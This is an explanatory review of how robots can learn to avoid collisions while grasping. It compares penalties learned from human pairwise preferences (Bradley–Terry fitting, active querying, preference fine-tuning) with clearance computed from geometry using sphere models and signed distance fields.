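# Learning to avoid collisions in robotic grasping from human preference comparisons

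## Grasp attempts, unwanted contact and pairwise comparisons

Robotic grasping means using a robot arm to take hold of an object and pick it up. A firm grip is nearly enough when the object stands alone, but most objects in kitchens, shops and warehouses stand next to others, which the arm can knock over while picking up the right one. Engineers usually guard against this by checking the planned movement against a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Another approach, borrowed from machine learning, is to show people two attempts at the same grasp, ask which one they prefer, and fit a scoring function to many such answers. Researchers hope the function will give low scores to grasps that hit other objects or nearly do.

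### From depth image to lift

A grasp attempt is one try at picking up an object, including the approach, the closing of the gripper and the lift. First, a depth camera records the distance to each visible point. Software turns the image into a point cloud (a set of points in space) and separates out the points that belong to the target, the object the robot should pick up. Everything else the robot could touch, including the table or shelf, is a non-target.

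A grasp generator then proposes candidate grasps, which are untried positions and orientations for the gripper. *GraspGen* (Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model that starts from random gripper poses and moves them, in ten denoising steps, towards places where a grip is likely to hold. Some of the resulting grasps are still bad, so a second network estimates each candidate's chance of success and ranks them. The top 100 go to a motion planner, which searches for a path from the arm's current posture to each grasp and drops any candidate that the arm cannot reach or that would put it in a collision.

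The arm normally moves first to a "pre-grasp" pose, a short distance back from the grasp along the line of approach. From there the gripper moves in, closes and lifts. *Grasp-MPC* (Yamada, Murali and colleagues, 2025) sets this distance at 10 cm on its real robot, but at 6 cm in its simulated shelves and cupboards because many of those scenes did not have room for 10 cm.

Few candidate grasps meet all of these requirements in a crowded scene. *GraspNet-1Billion* is a large collection of tabletop scenes with known grasps. *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments* (2026) reports that only 24.1% of the individual grasps checked from it were within reach, had a path to the pre-grasp pose and avoided collisions on the final approach. The arm must also withdraw after grasping. When Murali and colleagues gave a planner known good grasps and an exact map of the simulated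 scene, it grasped the object 65% of the time but completed the whole task only 49.2% of the time, partly because in many scenes the arm could reach the object but had no collision-free path back.

Many recent robots skip these separate stages. A vision-language-action model is a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The robot still approaches the object, closes its gripper and lifts, but nothing checks the path before the arm moves unless someone adds a planner.

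### A mug between a glass and a wall

Suppose a mug stands on an open shelf. A drinking glass stands 4 cm to its left, and the side wall of the shelf is 4 cm to its right. The robot has a gripper with two parallel fingers and an instruction to fetch the mug. Here are three ways it could go, all of which end with the mug in the air:

- The rim grasp: the gripper comes down from above and pinches the front edge of the mug, one finger inside and one outside. No part of the robot comes within 3 cm of the glass or the wall.
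- The close pass: the fingers go down on either side of the mug, and the left one slides past the glass with 3 mm to spare.
- The push: the robot tries the same grasp as in the close pass, but the hand arrives 1 cm too far to the left. The finger meets the glass and shoves it 7 mm along the shelf. The glass stays upright.

Contact between the fingers and the mug is part of the task. A collision is contact between the robot, or the object it holds, and a non-target. The push therefore contains one, and the rim grasp would contain one too if the mug scraped the wall on its way up. (The board under the mug needs an exception, since the mug is touching it before the robot arrives. Contact with the board counts only once the mug has left it.)

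Clearance is the smallest distance between the robot and any non-target during the attempt. Once the gripper has closed, it makes sense to count the mug as part of the robot. *FetchBench* (Han, Defay and colleagues, 2024) does this when planning the way out, treating the held object as an extra link of the arm. The rim grasp then has a clearance of 3 cm, assuming a clean lift, and the close pass has a clearance of 3 mm. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) instead uses "clearance" to mean how far the arm's path bends away from a straight line, which may have little to do with the distance to the nearest glass.

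A near-contact grasp is a collision-free attempt whose clearance is smaller than a stated margin. With a margin of 1 cm, the close pass is a near-contact grasp and the rim grasp is not. Near-contact grasps matter because robots don't execute plans exactly. Yamada and colleagues tested their system with errors of up to 2 cm and 18 degrees in the grasp pose, and an error half that size turns the close pass into the push. The map can also be wrong, because a camera doesn't see the backs of objects. Han and colleagues gave one planner known good grasps but only a partial point cloud. It found an apparently collision-free path to the pre-grasp pose in 95% of tasks, but the arm reached that pose in 68%.

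Researchers disagree on how much contact counts as a collision. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) counts any touch of a "distractor", an object that plays no part in the task. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a rule treats a 2 mm nudge of a cup the same as sweeping the cup off the table. It counts a collision only when a non-target object has moved more than 1 cm or turned more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or when the robot keeps pressing on fixed furniture with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The nudge is therefore a collision under the first rule, but under the second only if it turns the cup more than 0.1 radians.

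There is a case for tolerating some contact. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, point out that a robot may touch the table while picking up a cup, or may have to move one object aside to reach another. The industrial bin-picking system in *Pickalo* (2026) builds this tolerance into its planner, which lets the gripper brush neighbouring parts on the way to the grasp but not touch the bin or the table. That is sensible for a bin of metal parts but would be a poor rule for a shelf of glassware, because whether contact is acceptable depends on what the neighbouring objects are, which a distance in millimetres does not capture.

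### What a successful lift leaves out

Researchers usually evaluate a grasping system by its success rate, which generally depends only on the target. Yamada and colleagues count a grasp as successful if the object rises by at least 1 cm. By that measure, the rim grasp, the close pass and the push are equally good.

The same blind spot can enter earlier, when the ranking network learns which grasps are good. Murali and colleagues produced their training labels by simulating a gripper that holds an object in empty space and shakes it. A grasp succeeds if the gripper keeps hold of the object. There is no glass nearby, so the labels give the network no reason to rank the rim grasp above the close pass, and it could well rank a firm hold around the body of the mug highest. Some systems compensate with a rule of thumb. The one in *Single-View Shape Completion for Robotic Grasping in Clutter* (2025)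 favours grasps that approach within a cone around the vertical, since these are less likely to hit neighbouring objects.

Longer household tasks have the same problem. BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulated benchmark of chores, and its standard score depends on where the target objects end up. Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note that a robot can drop the chopping board on the floor while slicing vegetables and lose no points. They had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of the winning entry in the benchmark's 2025 challenge. Collisions were common, and the robot almost always hit something other than the object it was handling.

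Success rates fall considerably when successes involving a collision are excluded. In RoboPRO's cluttered scenes, π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 61% of tasks, but only 48% without a collision, so about one success in five involved one. The older π0 completed 47% of the cluttered tasks in both RoboPRO and *Distracted Robot*, but its collision-free share was 33% in RoboPRO and 9.3% in *Distracted Robot*. The stricter definition of a collision probably explains some of that gap, but it is impossible to say how much, because the robots and tasks differed and Li and colleagues had also trained the model on demonstrations that steer around obstacles. All these figures come from simulations by overlapping teams at Huawei's Canadian laboratories, so an independent replication would be useful.

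Robots that succeed more often do not always collide less. Of the three models Li and colleagues compared, π0.5 had both the highest success rate in clutter and the lowest collision rate. The framework described in *MOSAIC* (2026) gives π0.5 extra information about obstacles and depth. On the same benchmark, it raised success in clutter by about five percentage points, but the collision rate also rose, from 39.7% to 44.8%. *MOSAIC* attributes this to the improved robot attempting and completing more manipulations, which gives it more chances to hit something. A study that reports only success rates therefore does not show whether collisions rose or fell.

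### Clutter and novel scenes

Clutter means non-target objects in or near the space the robot has to move through. It can confuse the camera or get in the robot's way. Li and colleagues focus on obstruction. They place 6 to 15 obstacles inside the volume that the arm sweeps through in a successful demonstration, so the robot has to go around them. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli and colleagues scatter 1 to 12 objects and measure how busy the scene looks, using variation in colour, contrast and orientation in the robot's view and in a view from above. Both benchmarks keep some space between objects, so gaps as tight as those around the mug may be rarer in them than on a real shelf.

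A novel scene is a test scene whose objects, layout, density or furniture were absent from the training data, so tests on novel scenes can differ in how much they change. Han and colleagues vary almost everything at once. They generate shelves, drawers, cabinets and baskets from random parameters and reserve about one in eight of their 5,544 objects for testing. In their tests with unfamiliar objects, Li and colleagues use new targets and obstacles but keep the spatial layout the same. Passing such a test shows that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects in a familiar layout, which is a weaker result than handling unfamiliar furniture.

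### Comparing attempts in pairs

For a robot to favour the rim grasp over the push, its software has to rate the rim grasp higher, which it can do with a reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, define this as a function that assigns a single number to each trajectory, meaning the robot's whole movement. An engineer could write one by hand, giving one point for lifting the mug and subtracting something for touching the glass. The engineer would then have to decide how much to subtract, whether a scrape along the wall is as bad as a 7 mm shove, and whether to penalise the close pass at all. If the penalty is large enough, the robot scores highest by leaving the arm where it is.

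Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe this difficulty in general terms in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Success is often hard to define and measure, and a system that learns from a badly specified reward may find ways to collect it without doing what the designer wanted. They survey an alternative in which researchers fit a reward model to people's judgements instead of writing the reward function themselves. They trace the modern version of this approach to two papers that independently proposed it in 2011. The typical judgement is a pairwise preference, which states which of two attempts is better. The person judging does not need to be able to operate the robot or give a nudged glass a numerical score.

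People are not perfectly consistent, so the fitting needs some assumption about how choices relate to scores. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of attempts A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The chance that a person picks A over B depends only on A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the person picks A half the time, and if A's score is 1 higher, about 73% of the time. Jeon and colleagues use a slightly more general version that multiplies the scores by a number β, which represents how reliably people choose the better option. Setting β to 1 gives the formula above.

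The predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Comparisons can therefore rank the rim grasp above the close pass and the close pass above the push, but they do not by themselves set a score below which an attempt is unsafe. We can also learn from them only about what differs within the pair. Jeon and colleagues give the example of two routes to the same goal, one of which crosses a rug. Choosing between them tells us about the person's view of the rug, but not of the goal. Likewise, a person who prefers the rim grasp to the push tells us nothing about lifting, because both attempts lift the mug. The reason may be the glass or a grip that looked steadier.

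A paper with "preference" in its title doesn't necessarily use human choices. *EvolvingGrasp* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs of hand poses, and the preferred poses can come either from people or from a simulator that tests whether the grip holds. Only the choices made by people could reflect an opinion about the glass.

### Three views and what divides them

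The disagreement is about the safety criterion, the rule that penalizes an attempt or rules it out for coming too close to non-targets. Some would learn the criterion from people's comparisons, fitting the penalty as part of a reward model; general-purpose robot reward models such as *Robometer* (2026) already learn from comparisons between trajectories. Others see no need for human judgments because software can compute clearance from geometry, for instance from the distances between obstacles and a set of spheres that stand in for the arm, as in *Steer2Grasp* (2026). Still others would keep safety out of the reward and impose it as a constraint, a limit on cost or collision probability that no amount of task success can offset.

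Which of these is right depends largely on three factual questions. Can people judge near-contact reliably, or does a 3 mm gap look the same to them as a 3 cm one? Does training on their preferences reduce collisions, or does it only make grasps succeed more often? Does any reduction hold when the shelf is fuller or the glass is new to the robot?

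## The case for learning the penalty from human comparisons

One reason to learn the penalty from people's choices is that hand-written measures have done poorly even at the simpler task of telling a good grip from a bad one.

### What hand-written measures leave out

Roboticists have proposed many formulas for grasp quality, most of them derived from analysing grasps in simulation. Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues, in *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2018), give two reasons to distrust these formulas. Balasubramanian and colleagues found in 2012 that grasps optimised for them did worse on real robots than grasps people had taught by moving the robot into place. Roa and Suárez reviewed the formulas in 2015 and pointed out that none suits every situation, because each captures only part of what makes a grasp good, such as stability or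 dexterity.

Both findings suggest that experts leave things out when they write down what they want, though neither is about collisions. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) mentions a simulated robot that was given a simple reward for sliding a block along a table and learned to slide the whole table instead.

The harm done by a touch depends on what the robot touches, so a hand-written formula would need different weights for a sponge and a wine glass. It might even need different weights for the same object in different states, because nudging a full cup is worse than nudging an empty one. A person watching recordings of two attempts can take all this into account when picking the better one.

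In *Data-efficient learning of object-centric grasp preferences*, Fleytoux, Ma and colleagues (2022) list similar cases that concern the target. A hammer's shape suggests gripping it by the handle, although most of the weight is at the other end. A robot shouldn't pick up glasses by the lens or touch fresh paint on an object. A camera image may not show any of this, so the researchers ask an expert which grasps to use and which to avoid. The same reasoning ought to apply to the objects around the target, though they didn't test that.

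### Comparing, scoring and showing

Researchers could instead ask people to score each attempt, say from 0 to 10. Pinsler and colleagues prefer comparisons because people compare things more reliably than they rate them on an absolute scale. They support this claim with work going back to L. L. Thurstone's 1927 "law of comparative judgement", and also cite evidence that people teaching robots would rather compare than score. A person who gives the first scraped glass a 4 doesn't know how bad later attempts will be, and may want to change that score after seeing a broken glass.

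Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, accepted that people are better at relative judgements but chose scores because a comparison has only two possible answers and so provides a single bit of information. They cite a review by the psychologist George Miller, who found that people judging something that varies along one dimension can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 3 to 15 levels. A score also lets a person indicate how much better one attempt was than another.

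On Miller's figures, a single score could give as much information as two to four comparisons. Comparisons are better only if people make them faster or with fewer errors, and Daniel and colleagues themselves cite two studies that found considerable noise in people's ratings of actions. Preferring comparisons is therefore reasonable, but the choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is for the task, and neither may be very accurate for gaps of a few millimetres.

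People could also teach the robot by demonstration, but Palan and colleagues argue that a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by remote control, and that people do not always want a machine to behave as they do; they want autonomous cars, for example, to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. Pinsler and colleagues add that grasping is especially awkward to demonstrate because a robot's hand differs from a human one. Still, a demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. Palan and colleagues use demonstrations to narrow down the possible reward functions, then comparisons to choose among those that remain. Fifteen people tried the system on a real arm and rated it better at learning what they wanted than a system that learned from demonstrations alone. Training it to perform a reaching task took about 30 minutes of a person's time.

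### Fitting the weights

Suppose people have compared pairs of recorded attempts at fetching the mug, and the reward model to be fitted to their answers has this form:

R = w_s × lifted − w_c × max(0, 1 − clearance / 20 mm)

Here "lifted" is 1 if the target is lifted and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the penalty, which is zero at clearances of 20 mm or more and rises linearly to w_c as the clearance falls to zero. The designer chose the linear shape and the 20 mm margin. People's choices will determine the two weights, w_s for success and w_c for closeness.

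Take three attempts at picking up the mug:

- A lifts the mug with a clearance of 25 mm, so R(A) = w_s.
- B lifts the mug with a clearance of 5 mm, so R(B) = w_s − 0.75 w_c.
- C keeps a clearance of 25 mm but fails to lift the mug, so R(C) = 0.

Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of preferring one attempt to the other. Both attempts lift the mug, so w_s cancels:

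0.75 w_c = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197, which gives w_c ≈ 2.93

Suppose also that 70% prefer B to C, which means that most people would rather have the mug with a close shave than not have it at all. Then:

w_s − 0.75 w_c = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.847, which gives w_s ≈ 0.847 + 2.197 ≈ 3.04

Comparing A with C would provide a useful check on w_s but no information about w_c. Both attempts have the same clearance, so their penalties cancel and R(A) − R(C) = w_s. The model predicts that 95% of people will prefer A, whether w_c is 0.1 or 100. The same problem arises with any pair that differs only in success, even if both attempts pass the glass at 5 mm. Collecting a million such pairs would improve the estimate of w_s but not of w_c.

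The size of the penalty also depends on how much people disagree. If 80% had preferred A to B, w_c would have been 1.85, and at 95% it would have been 3.93. With only ten people answering, one person changing their mind would move the result from 2.93 to 1.85. If all ten prefer A, no finite weight fits best, because a larger w_c always brings the prediction closer to 100%. Something else then has to limit the weights, and Palan and colleagues require the vector of weights to have a length of at most 1. So when a single, very consistent person does the labelling, the answers show which attempts are better but give little idea of how much better.

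With thousands of pairs and many weights, nobody solves these equations by hand. Software looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is

loss = −ln P(the attempt that the person preferred)

The higher the probability the model gave to the person's choice, the smaller the loss. For the comparison of A and B, with 90% choosing A, the average loss falls from 0.46 at w_c = 1 to 0.33 at w_c = 2.93, then rises back to 0.46 at w_c = 6. The minimum is where the predicted share matches the observed one. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss to fit a neural network. Its annotator can also call a pair equal, but such pairs contribute nothing to the loss as written. That seems to discard useful information, since a tie is evidence that the two scores are close.

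Under the fitted weights, an attempt that lifts the mug but touches the glass has a clearance of zero and scores 3.04 − 2.93 = 0.11, slightly more than C, which touched nothing and lifted nothing. The model discourages collisions without forbidding them, which is the main complaint of those who want a separate constraint. However, nobody was asked to judge a collision. The 0.11 comes from extending the designer's straight line to zero clearance, and people might well regard touching the glass as much worse than passing it at 1 mm. To find out, the researcher would have to include pairs with actual contact and give contact its own term.

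The sponge can be given its own weight in the same way. Suppose attempt D lifts the mug while passing 5 mm from a sponge, with nothing else nearby, and only 55% of people prefer A to D. The sponge's weight is then ln(0.55 / 0.45) / 0.75 ≈ 0.27, about one eleventh of the glass's weight. The most attractive feature of this approach is that the designer never has to decide what a glass is worth compared with a sponge, although each kind of object needs a fresh set of comparisons unless the model can recognise fragile things.

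### What the reward model can see

The formula above works because somebody thought to include clearance. Palan and colleagues also assume that the robot knows from the start which features, or measurable properties of the movement, to measure, and their reward is a weighted sum of these features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, consider this assumption unrealistic. A robot arm that arrives at a factory to assemble chairs may have no feature for the angle of a chair leg, and they don't think its users should have to program one. They instead use a neural network to compute the reward from the robot's state, and train it on demonstrations, physical corrections and rankings together.

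A neural network removes the need to choose features, but its input must still contain the relevant information. In Mehta and Losey's chair example, the state includes the positions of the objects in the scene, so a network could in principle compute how close the arm came to each of them. If the state had contained only the arm's joints and the chair leg's position, the network could not have represented what people disliked about knocked-over glasses, no matter how often they objected. At best, it would have learned to avoid the places where glasses stood during training.

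### Choosing which pairs to show

People get tired of answering, and many pairs are hardly worth asking about. If the model already predicts with 99% confidence that people will prefer the rim grasp to one that sweeps the glass off the shelf, asking them will usually change nothing. Several research groups therefore use software to select which pairs to ask about, which is known as active learning.

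Palan and colleagues track which weight vectors might explain the person's answers so far and how plausible each one is. Every answer makes some of them less plausible. The software searches for a pair of movements for which either answer would rule out much of what remains. It scores each pair by the less informative of the two possible answers, so a question with a predictable answer scores badly. The search is difficult and can return two movements that are both useless for finding out what the person wants. To guard against this, Palan and colleagues also show the person's own demonstration, or whichever movement the person has liked best so far, so that at least one option is sensible.

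Daniel and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the robot asks a person to score an attempt only when its uncertainty about that attempt is large compared with the usual noise in the person's scores. Their reward model is a Gaussian process, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. In a simulated reaching task, raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 times the noise roughly halved the number of questions and had only a moderate effect on performance. They also propose asking only when the answer is likely to change what the robot does next. In the same task, this second rule did about as well as the best standard rule they had tried and needed fewer answers.

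That second rule is appealing for collisions because it doesn't waste questions on grasps the robot would never choose. But Daniel and colleagues' robot can ask only about attempts it has already made, so it has to topple a glass, in simulation or for real, before people can say how much they mind. The choice of scenes also matters at least as much as the choice of questions, because a robot that picks up only isolated objects will never produce a pair that could teach it about neighbouring ones, however well it chooses among its pairs.

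### Ranking candidate grasps

The simplest way to use a learned score is to rank the candidates from a grasp generator and execute the highest-scoring one. Fleytoux and colleagues do this with a classifier. Their expert labels individual grasps as good or as ones to avoid, rather than comparing pairs, but the classifier has the same role in the system as a reward model would.

For each candidate, the software cuts out a square patch of the camera image, centred on the grasp and rotated to match the gripper's angle. A neural network, trained beforehand on at least 40,000 unlabelled patches, compresses each patch into 32 numbers. A Gaussian process then estimates the probability that the expert would choose that grasp. Because most of the learning happens without labels, the system needs very few of them. On the Cornell dataset, which contains 885 images of 244 objects, choosing at random among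 the candidates gave an acceptable grasp 29% of the time. The system chose an acceptable grasp 66% of the time with 16 labels and more than 80% of the time with 80. The better of two neural networks trained on the same data reached 86.8% with 3,588 labels, and Fleytoux and colleagues' system exceeded that with 344.

This is good evidence that a small number of human judgements can steer a grasp generator, but it is weaker evidence about collisions, because each image showed one object on a plain background with nothing to collide with. A grasp counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with one that the expert had approved and its angle was within 30 degrees. With a gripper several centimetres wide, a grasp would usually still count as correct after the 1 cm shift that turned the close pass into the push. Fleytoux and colleagues also tested on objects that could appear in the training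 images, because they wanted the system to recognise familiar objects from new angles.

In a later test on a real arm with 28 objects, the robot chose a grasp the expert didn't want 17% of the time, and 20% of its grasps failed, with some overlap. Most of these failures happened because the generator had not proposed the grasp the expert preferred, or any good grasp. Any system that only ranks candidates has this limitation, because if every candidate passes within 3 mm of the glass, the best-ranked one does too.

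Ranking by clearance is also difficult because the robot has to choose an attempt before it moves, when nobody yet knows what the clearance will be. People judge attempts they have already seen.

### From human scores to synthetic preferences

Pinsler and colleagues built their system around that gap. They followed earlier work from the same Darmstadt laboratory, *Active Reward Learning* (2014), in which Daniel, Viering and colleagues argued that grasping has no reliable measure of success and proposed learning one from people. In the longer 2015 version of that paper, the robot tries a grasp and software reduces the result to a few numbers, called the outcome. A reward model predicts the score a person would give that outcome. Through reinforcement learning, the robot adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses movements) to raise the predicted score, and it occasionally repeats an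 attempt for a person to score.

Daniel and colleagues report that a reward model learned for grasping a box could also be used for grasping a pestle. A good grasp in their experiment held the object firmly and kept it the right way up. People scored the grasps, but on the real robot those people were the researchers, who knew what they hoped to see.

Pinsler and colleagues replaced the scores with pairwise preferences and added a second reward model. The first model predicts which of two outcomes a person would prefer. It works much like the Bradley–Terry model but assumes that the noise in people's judgements follows a normal distribution, so it uses that distribution instead of the logistic function to calculate the probability of a preference. In the grasping experiment, an outcome consisted of three numbers: how far the object had moved horizontally and vertically, and how much it had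 turned.

The second model predicts the reward from the planned movement, which in this case had ten parameters describing where the hand goes before and during the grasp and how it is turned. It is trained on the first model's scores for earlier attempts. People therefore compare results in three dimensions, which takes few comparisons, and the robot can still estimate how good a movement will be before making it. It uses these estimates to choose a type of grasp (a pinch, a power grasp or a medium wrap) and a place on the object. A separate policy for each type then works out the details of the movement.

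The robot asks for a preference only when it expects to learn enough from the answer. For two outcomes r and s, it imagines both answers and calculates how much each would change the first reward model. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another, and asks if

P(r preferred) × KL(model after "r", model now) + P(s preferred) × KL(model after "s", model now) > λ

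where λ is a threshold that the designer sets. Pinsler and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated arm that had to throw a ball at a target, choosing whether to throw from the left or from the right. Over 200 throws, the robot asked about 60 questions with λ at 0.3 and about 10 with λ at 0.9, and the final reward was only slightly lower with the higher threshold. Keeping two reward models also helped. After 500 throws, the robot chose the correct side 97% of the time with both models and 75% of the time when it had to learn directly from the parameters of the movement.

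For the grasping task, they simulated an arm with a multi-fingered hand and gave it 12 demonstrations of each type of grasp. Over the next 250 attempts, the success rate rose from 58% to 89%, averaged over three runs. They don't report results for any other method on this task, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement depends on the details of their method.

To make the experiments reproducible, Pinsler and colleagues simulated these preferences instead of collecting them from people. They scored two consecutive attempts with a reward function they had written, added random noise to each score, and recorded the attempt with the higher result as the preferred one. The function gave points for lifting the object and for the number of contacts between hand and object, and took points away if the object had turned. It had no term for collisions. The rise from 58% to 89% shows that a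 robot can recover something like a hidden reward from noisy comparisons and use it to grasp better. It isn't evidence about what people prefer, and the improvement was only in grasp success.

Daniel and colleagues offer some support for using a program in place of a human. On their simulated reaching task, the robot learned in much the same way from a human as from a program that returned the true reward plus noise. But the task was to bring the tip of the arm to a given point, which a person can judge fairly easily. Human error near a glass may be less like random noise. If small gaps look bigger from the camera's side, for example, people will make the same mistake every time, and collecting more answers won't average it out. Pinsler and colleagues acknowledge that larger experiments with human teachers are still needed, partly to see how their reward models perform under a different kind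 of noise.

Human teachers alone would not have taught this robot to avoid collisions, because the three numbers in the outcome describe only the object it was grasping. The reward model could not distinguish two attempts that moved the mug in the same way, even if one also knocked over the glass. Adding the smallest clearance as a fourth number would be a simple change, but someone would have to measure it, most directly by computing it from geometry.

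### Fine-tuning a model that can already grasp

Training from scratch is less common now that robots can start from a policy or generator already trained on many examples. Comparisons then adjust its behavior. FDPP, a system by Chen and colleagues, starts with a diffusion policy, which has learned from human demonstrations to turn random noise into a sequence of movements. A human annotator compares pairs of moments from the policy's attempts, and 1,024 pairs are enough to train each reward model. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to increase the learned reward.

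One of their three tests comes close to learning a penalty for being in the wrong place. The robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target on a flat surface, and the preference is for the robot's tip to stay out of a rectangle in the bottom right corner. The fitted reward was low inside the rectangle and higher on the other side. It stayed near zero in places the training attempts had never visited, so the model neither penalized nor favored them.

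Fine-tuning probably raised the percentage of attempts that stayed out of the rectangle from 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues describe these figures as the percentage that entered it, but they also describe the robot taking a longer way round to avoid it. The detour lowered the success rate from 98% to 90% and roughly doubled the average number of steps per attempt.

The other two tests involved stacking one block on another, with a preference either for placing the blocks' centres close together or for lining up their sides. The average final distance between the centres fell from 3.9 cm to 0.9 cm, and the average misalignment from 33 to 21 degrees. Success rose slightly, from 88% to 92% with the first preference and to 96% with the second, presumably because a well-placed block is less likely to fall off. A preference about clearance is more like the rectangle, since keeping away from things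 generally makes a task harder.

Chen and colleagues also had pairs from which only one weight could be learned. Their annotator judged where the robot's tip was, or how the blocks were placed, and not whether the robot was completing its task. The learned reward for the pushing test therefore has no term corresponding to w_s, and on its own would give the robot no reason to push the block. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original policy, again measured by the KL divergence. The robot's success rate fell sharply when this penalty was too small, and its behaviour hardly changed when the penalty was too large. The penalty's size has to be tuned by hand, much like the penalty for touching the glass, so the comparisons have not replaced all of the hand-tuning they were supposed to.

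Of the studies in this line, FDPP has the clearest evidence that human comparisons can change where a robot goes. All of that evidence comes from simulation, and the researchers decided on the preference before each test. A programmer could have written "stay out of this rectangle" in one line. The experiments show that labels can convey a known rule, but the argument about the sponge and the glass depends on labels conveying a rule that nobody has written down. The rectangle also never moved, so the robot could learn to avoid a location without learning to keep its distance from an object. Chen and colleagues hope to have a vision-language model produce the labels from a written description of the preference, in which case no person would make the comparisons.

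Zhu and colleagues do without a separate reward model. EvolvingGrasp, their generator of poses for a multi-fingered hand, uses a method that they call Handpose-wise Preference Optimization. It extends Direct Preference Optimization, a technique that puts the following quantity in place of the score in the Bradley–Terry formula:

score of a grasp = β × ln(probability under the new generator / probability under the original generator)

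A grasp has a positive score if the new generator produces it more often than the original one did. Training raises the scores of preferred grasps relative to the others, which changes the generator directly. The constant β sets how strongly a change in probability affects the score. Direct Preference Optimization works on pairs, but Zhu and colleagues add up the scores of all the preferred grasps in a batch and subtract those of all the rest. The two groups can therefore differ in size, which is convenient when nine grasps out of ten are bad. With this method, each label records only which group a grasp belongs to, not that it was preferred to another particular grasp.

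In the benchmark tests, the preferences came from a simulator. It tried to move the object in six directions, and a grasp counted as preferred if the object never shifted more than 2 cm. With the generator's most thorough setting, this fine-tuning raised the share of grasps that passed the same test from 75.6% to 80.3% on one dataset and from 56.8% to 60.8% on another, but by less than one percentage point on the other two. These gains are modest, and Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on the same objects they used for testing. They also report penetration depth, which measures how far the simulated fingers sink into the target object and is not a measure of collisions.

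In a few demonstrations, which Zhu and colleagues illustrate with pictures, people chose the preferred grasps. At first the hand covered a camera's lens or a bottle's nozzle, but after ten rounds of feedback it left them clear. No test of grip strength would have detected a covered lens, so these pictures support the case for human judgement better than the benchmark figures do. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many people took part or how often the change occurred. The generator received only a point cloud of the target, so it could learn to keep the hand off the lens of the camera it was grasping, but not to avoid a glass standing next to the camera.

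## The case for computing clearance from geometry

Software can use the shapes and positions of a robot's finger and a glass to calculate whether they collide, so on this view there is no need to ask people. A programmer can measure the clearance of every attempt and penalise or reject those with too little, whereas paying annotators to judge the same gaps by eye costs more and introduces their mistakes.

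Computing clearance takes far less effort than collecting human comparisons. FDPP needed 1,024 human comparisons for each of its reward models. In *ClutterDexGrasp*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a robot hand in 16,384 simulated scenes at once, and computing the distances from its fingers to the objects around them took 6 milliseconds for all the scenes together. A program can also measure clearance at moments when the arm would block the view of a person watching a video.

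### From spheres to clearance

Comparing the exact shape of a robot with the exact shape of every object is slow, so planners usually represent the robot as a set of overlapping spheres. A sphere has only a centre and a radius, and the robot's joint angles determine where each centre is.

The surroundings become a signed distance field (SDF), a function that gives the distance from any point in space to the nearest surface. The distance is positive outside an object, zero on its surface and negative inside it. For a sphere with centre c and radius ρ,

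gap = SDF(c) − ρ

The clearance is the smallest gap over all the spheres and every moment of the attempt. Suppose an 8 mm-radius sphere covers the left fingertip. In the close pass, its centre comes within 11 mm of the glass, so the gap is 3 mm. In the push, the hand is 1 cm further left, which would put the centre 1 mm from the glass and make the gap −7 mm. Solid objects can't overlap, so the glass moves 7 mm instead.

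On a real robot, the shapes have to come from cameras. The robot in *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) has four calibrated depth cameras around the scene, and its software merges their images into one point cloud. The software covers the arm and gripper with 56 spheres and declares a collision if any point of the scene lies within 1 cm of them, so it would reject the close pass. Before checking, it removes the robot's own body from the point cloud by deleting every point closer to the spheres than a set threshold. This makes the starting position collision-free by definition, but it would presumably also delete part of a glass that the gripper was already touching.

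*Real-time Perception meets Reactive Motion Generation* (2017) already describes a robot with separate distance fields for the target, the table and the other obstacles. Separate fields suit grasping because the fingers should touch only the target. The slope of a field also gives the direction of the nearest surface, which a controller can use to move the robot away from it.

More recent planners apply the check to a whole movement. *cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) searches for a smooth, short and energy-saving path in which no part of the robot overlaps the scene at any step, so a smoother path can't make up for a collision. Advocates of a separate constraint want the same thing, but they often add a filter that corrects the robot's commands while it moves.

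### Rejecting candidates that collide

The simplest way to use a collision check is to generate many candidate grasps and discard those that fail it. GraspGen's pipeline does this both in simulation and on a real arm. This filtering requires no training, and adapting it to a different shelf or gripper requires only a new geometric model.

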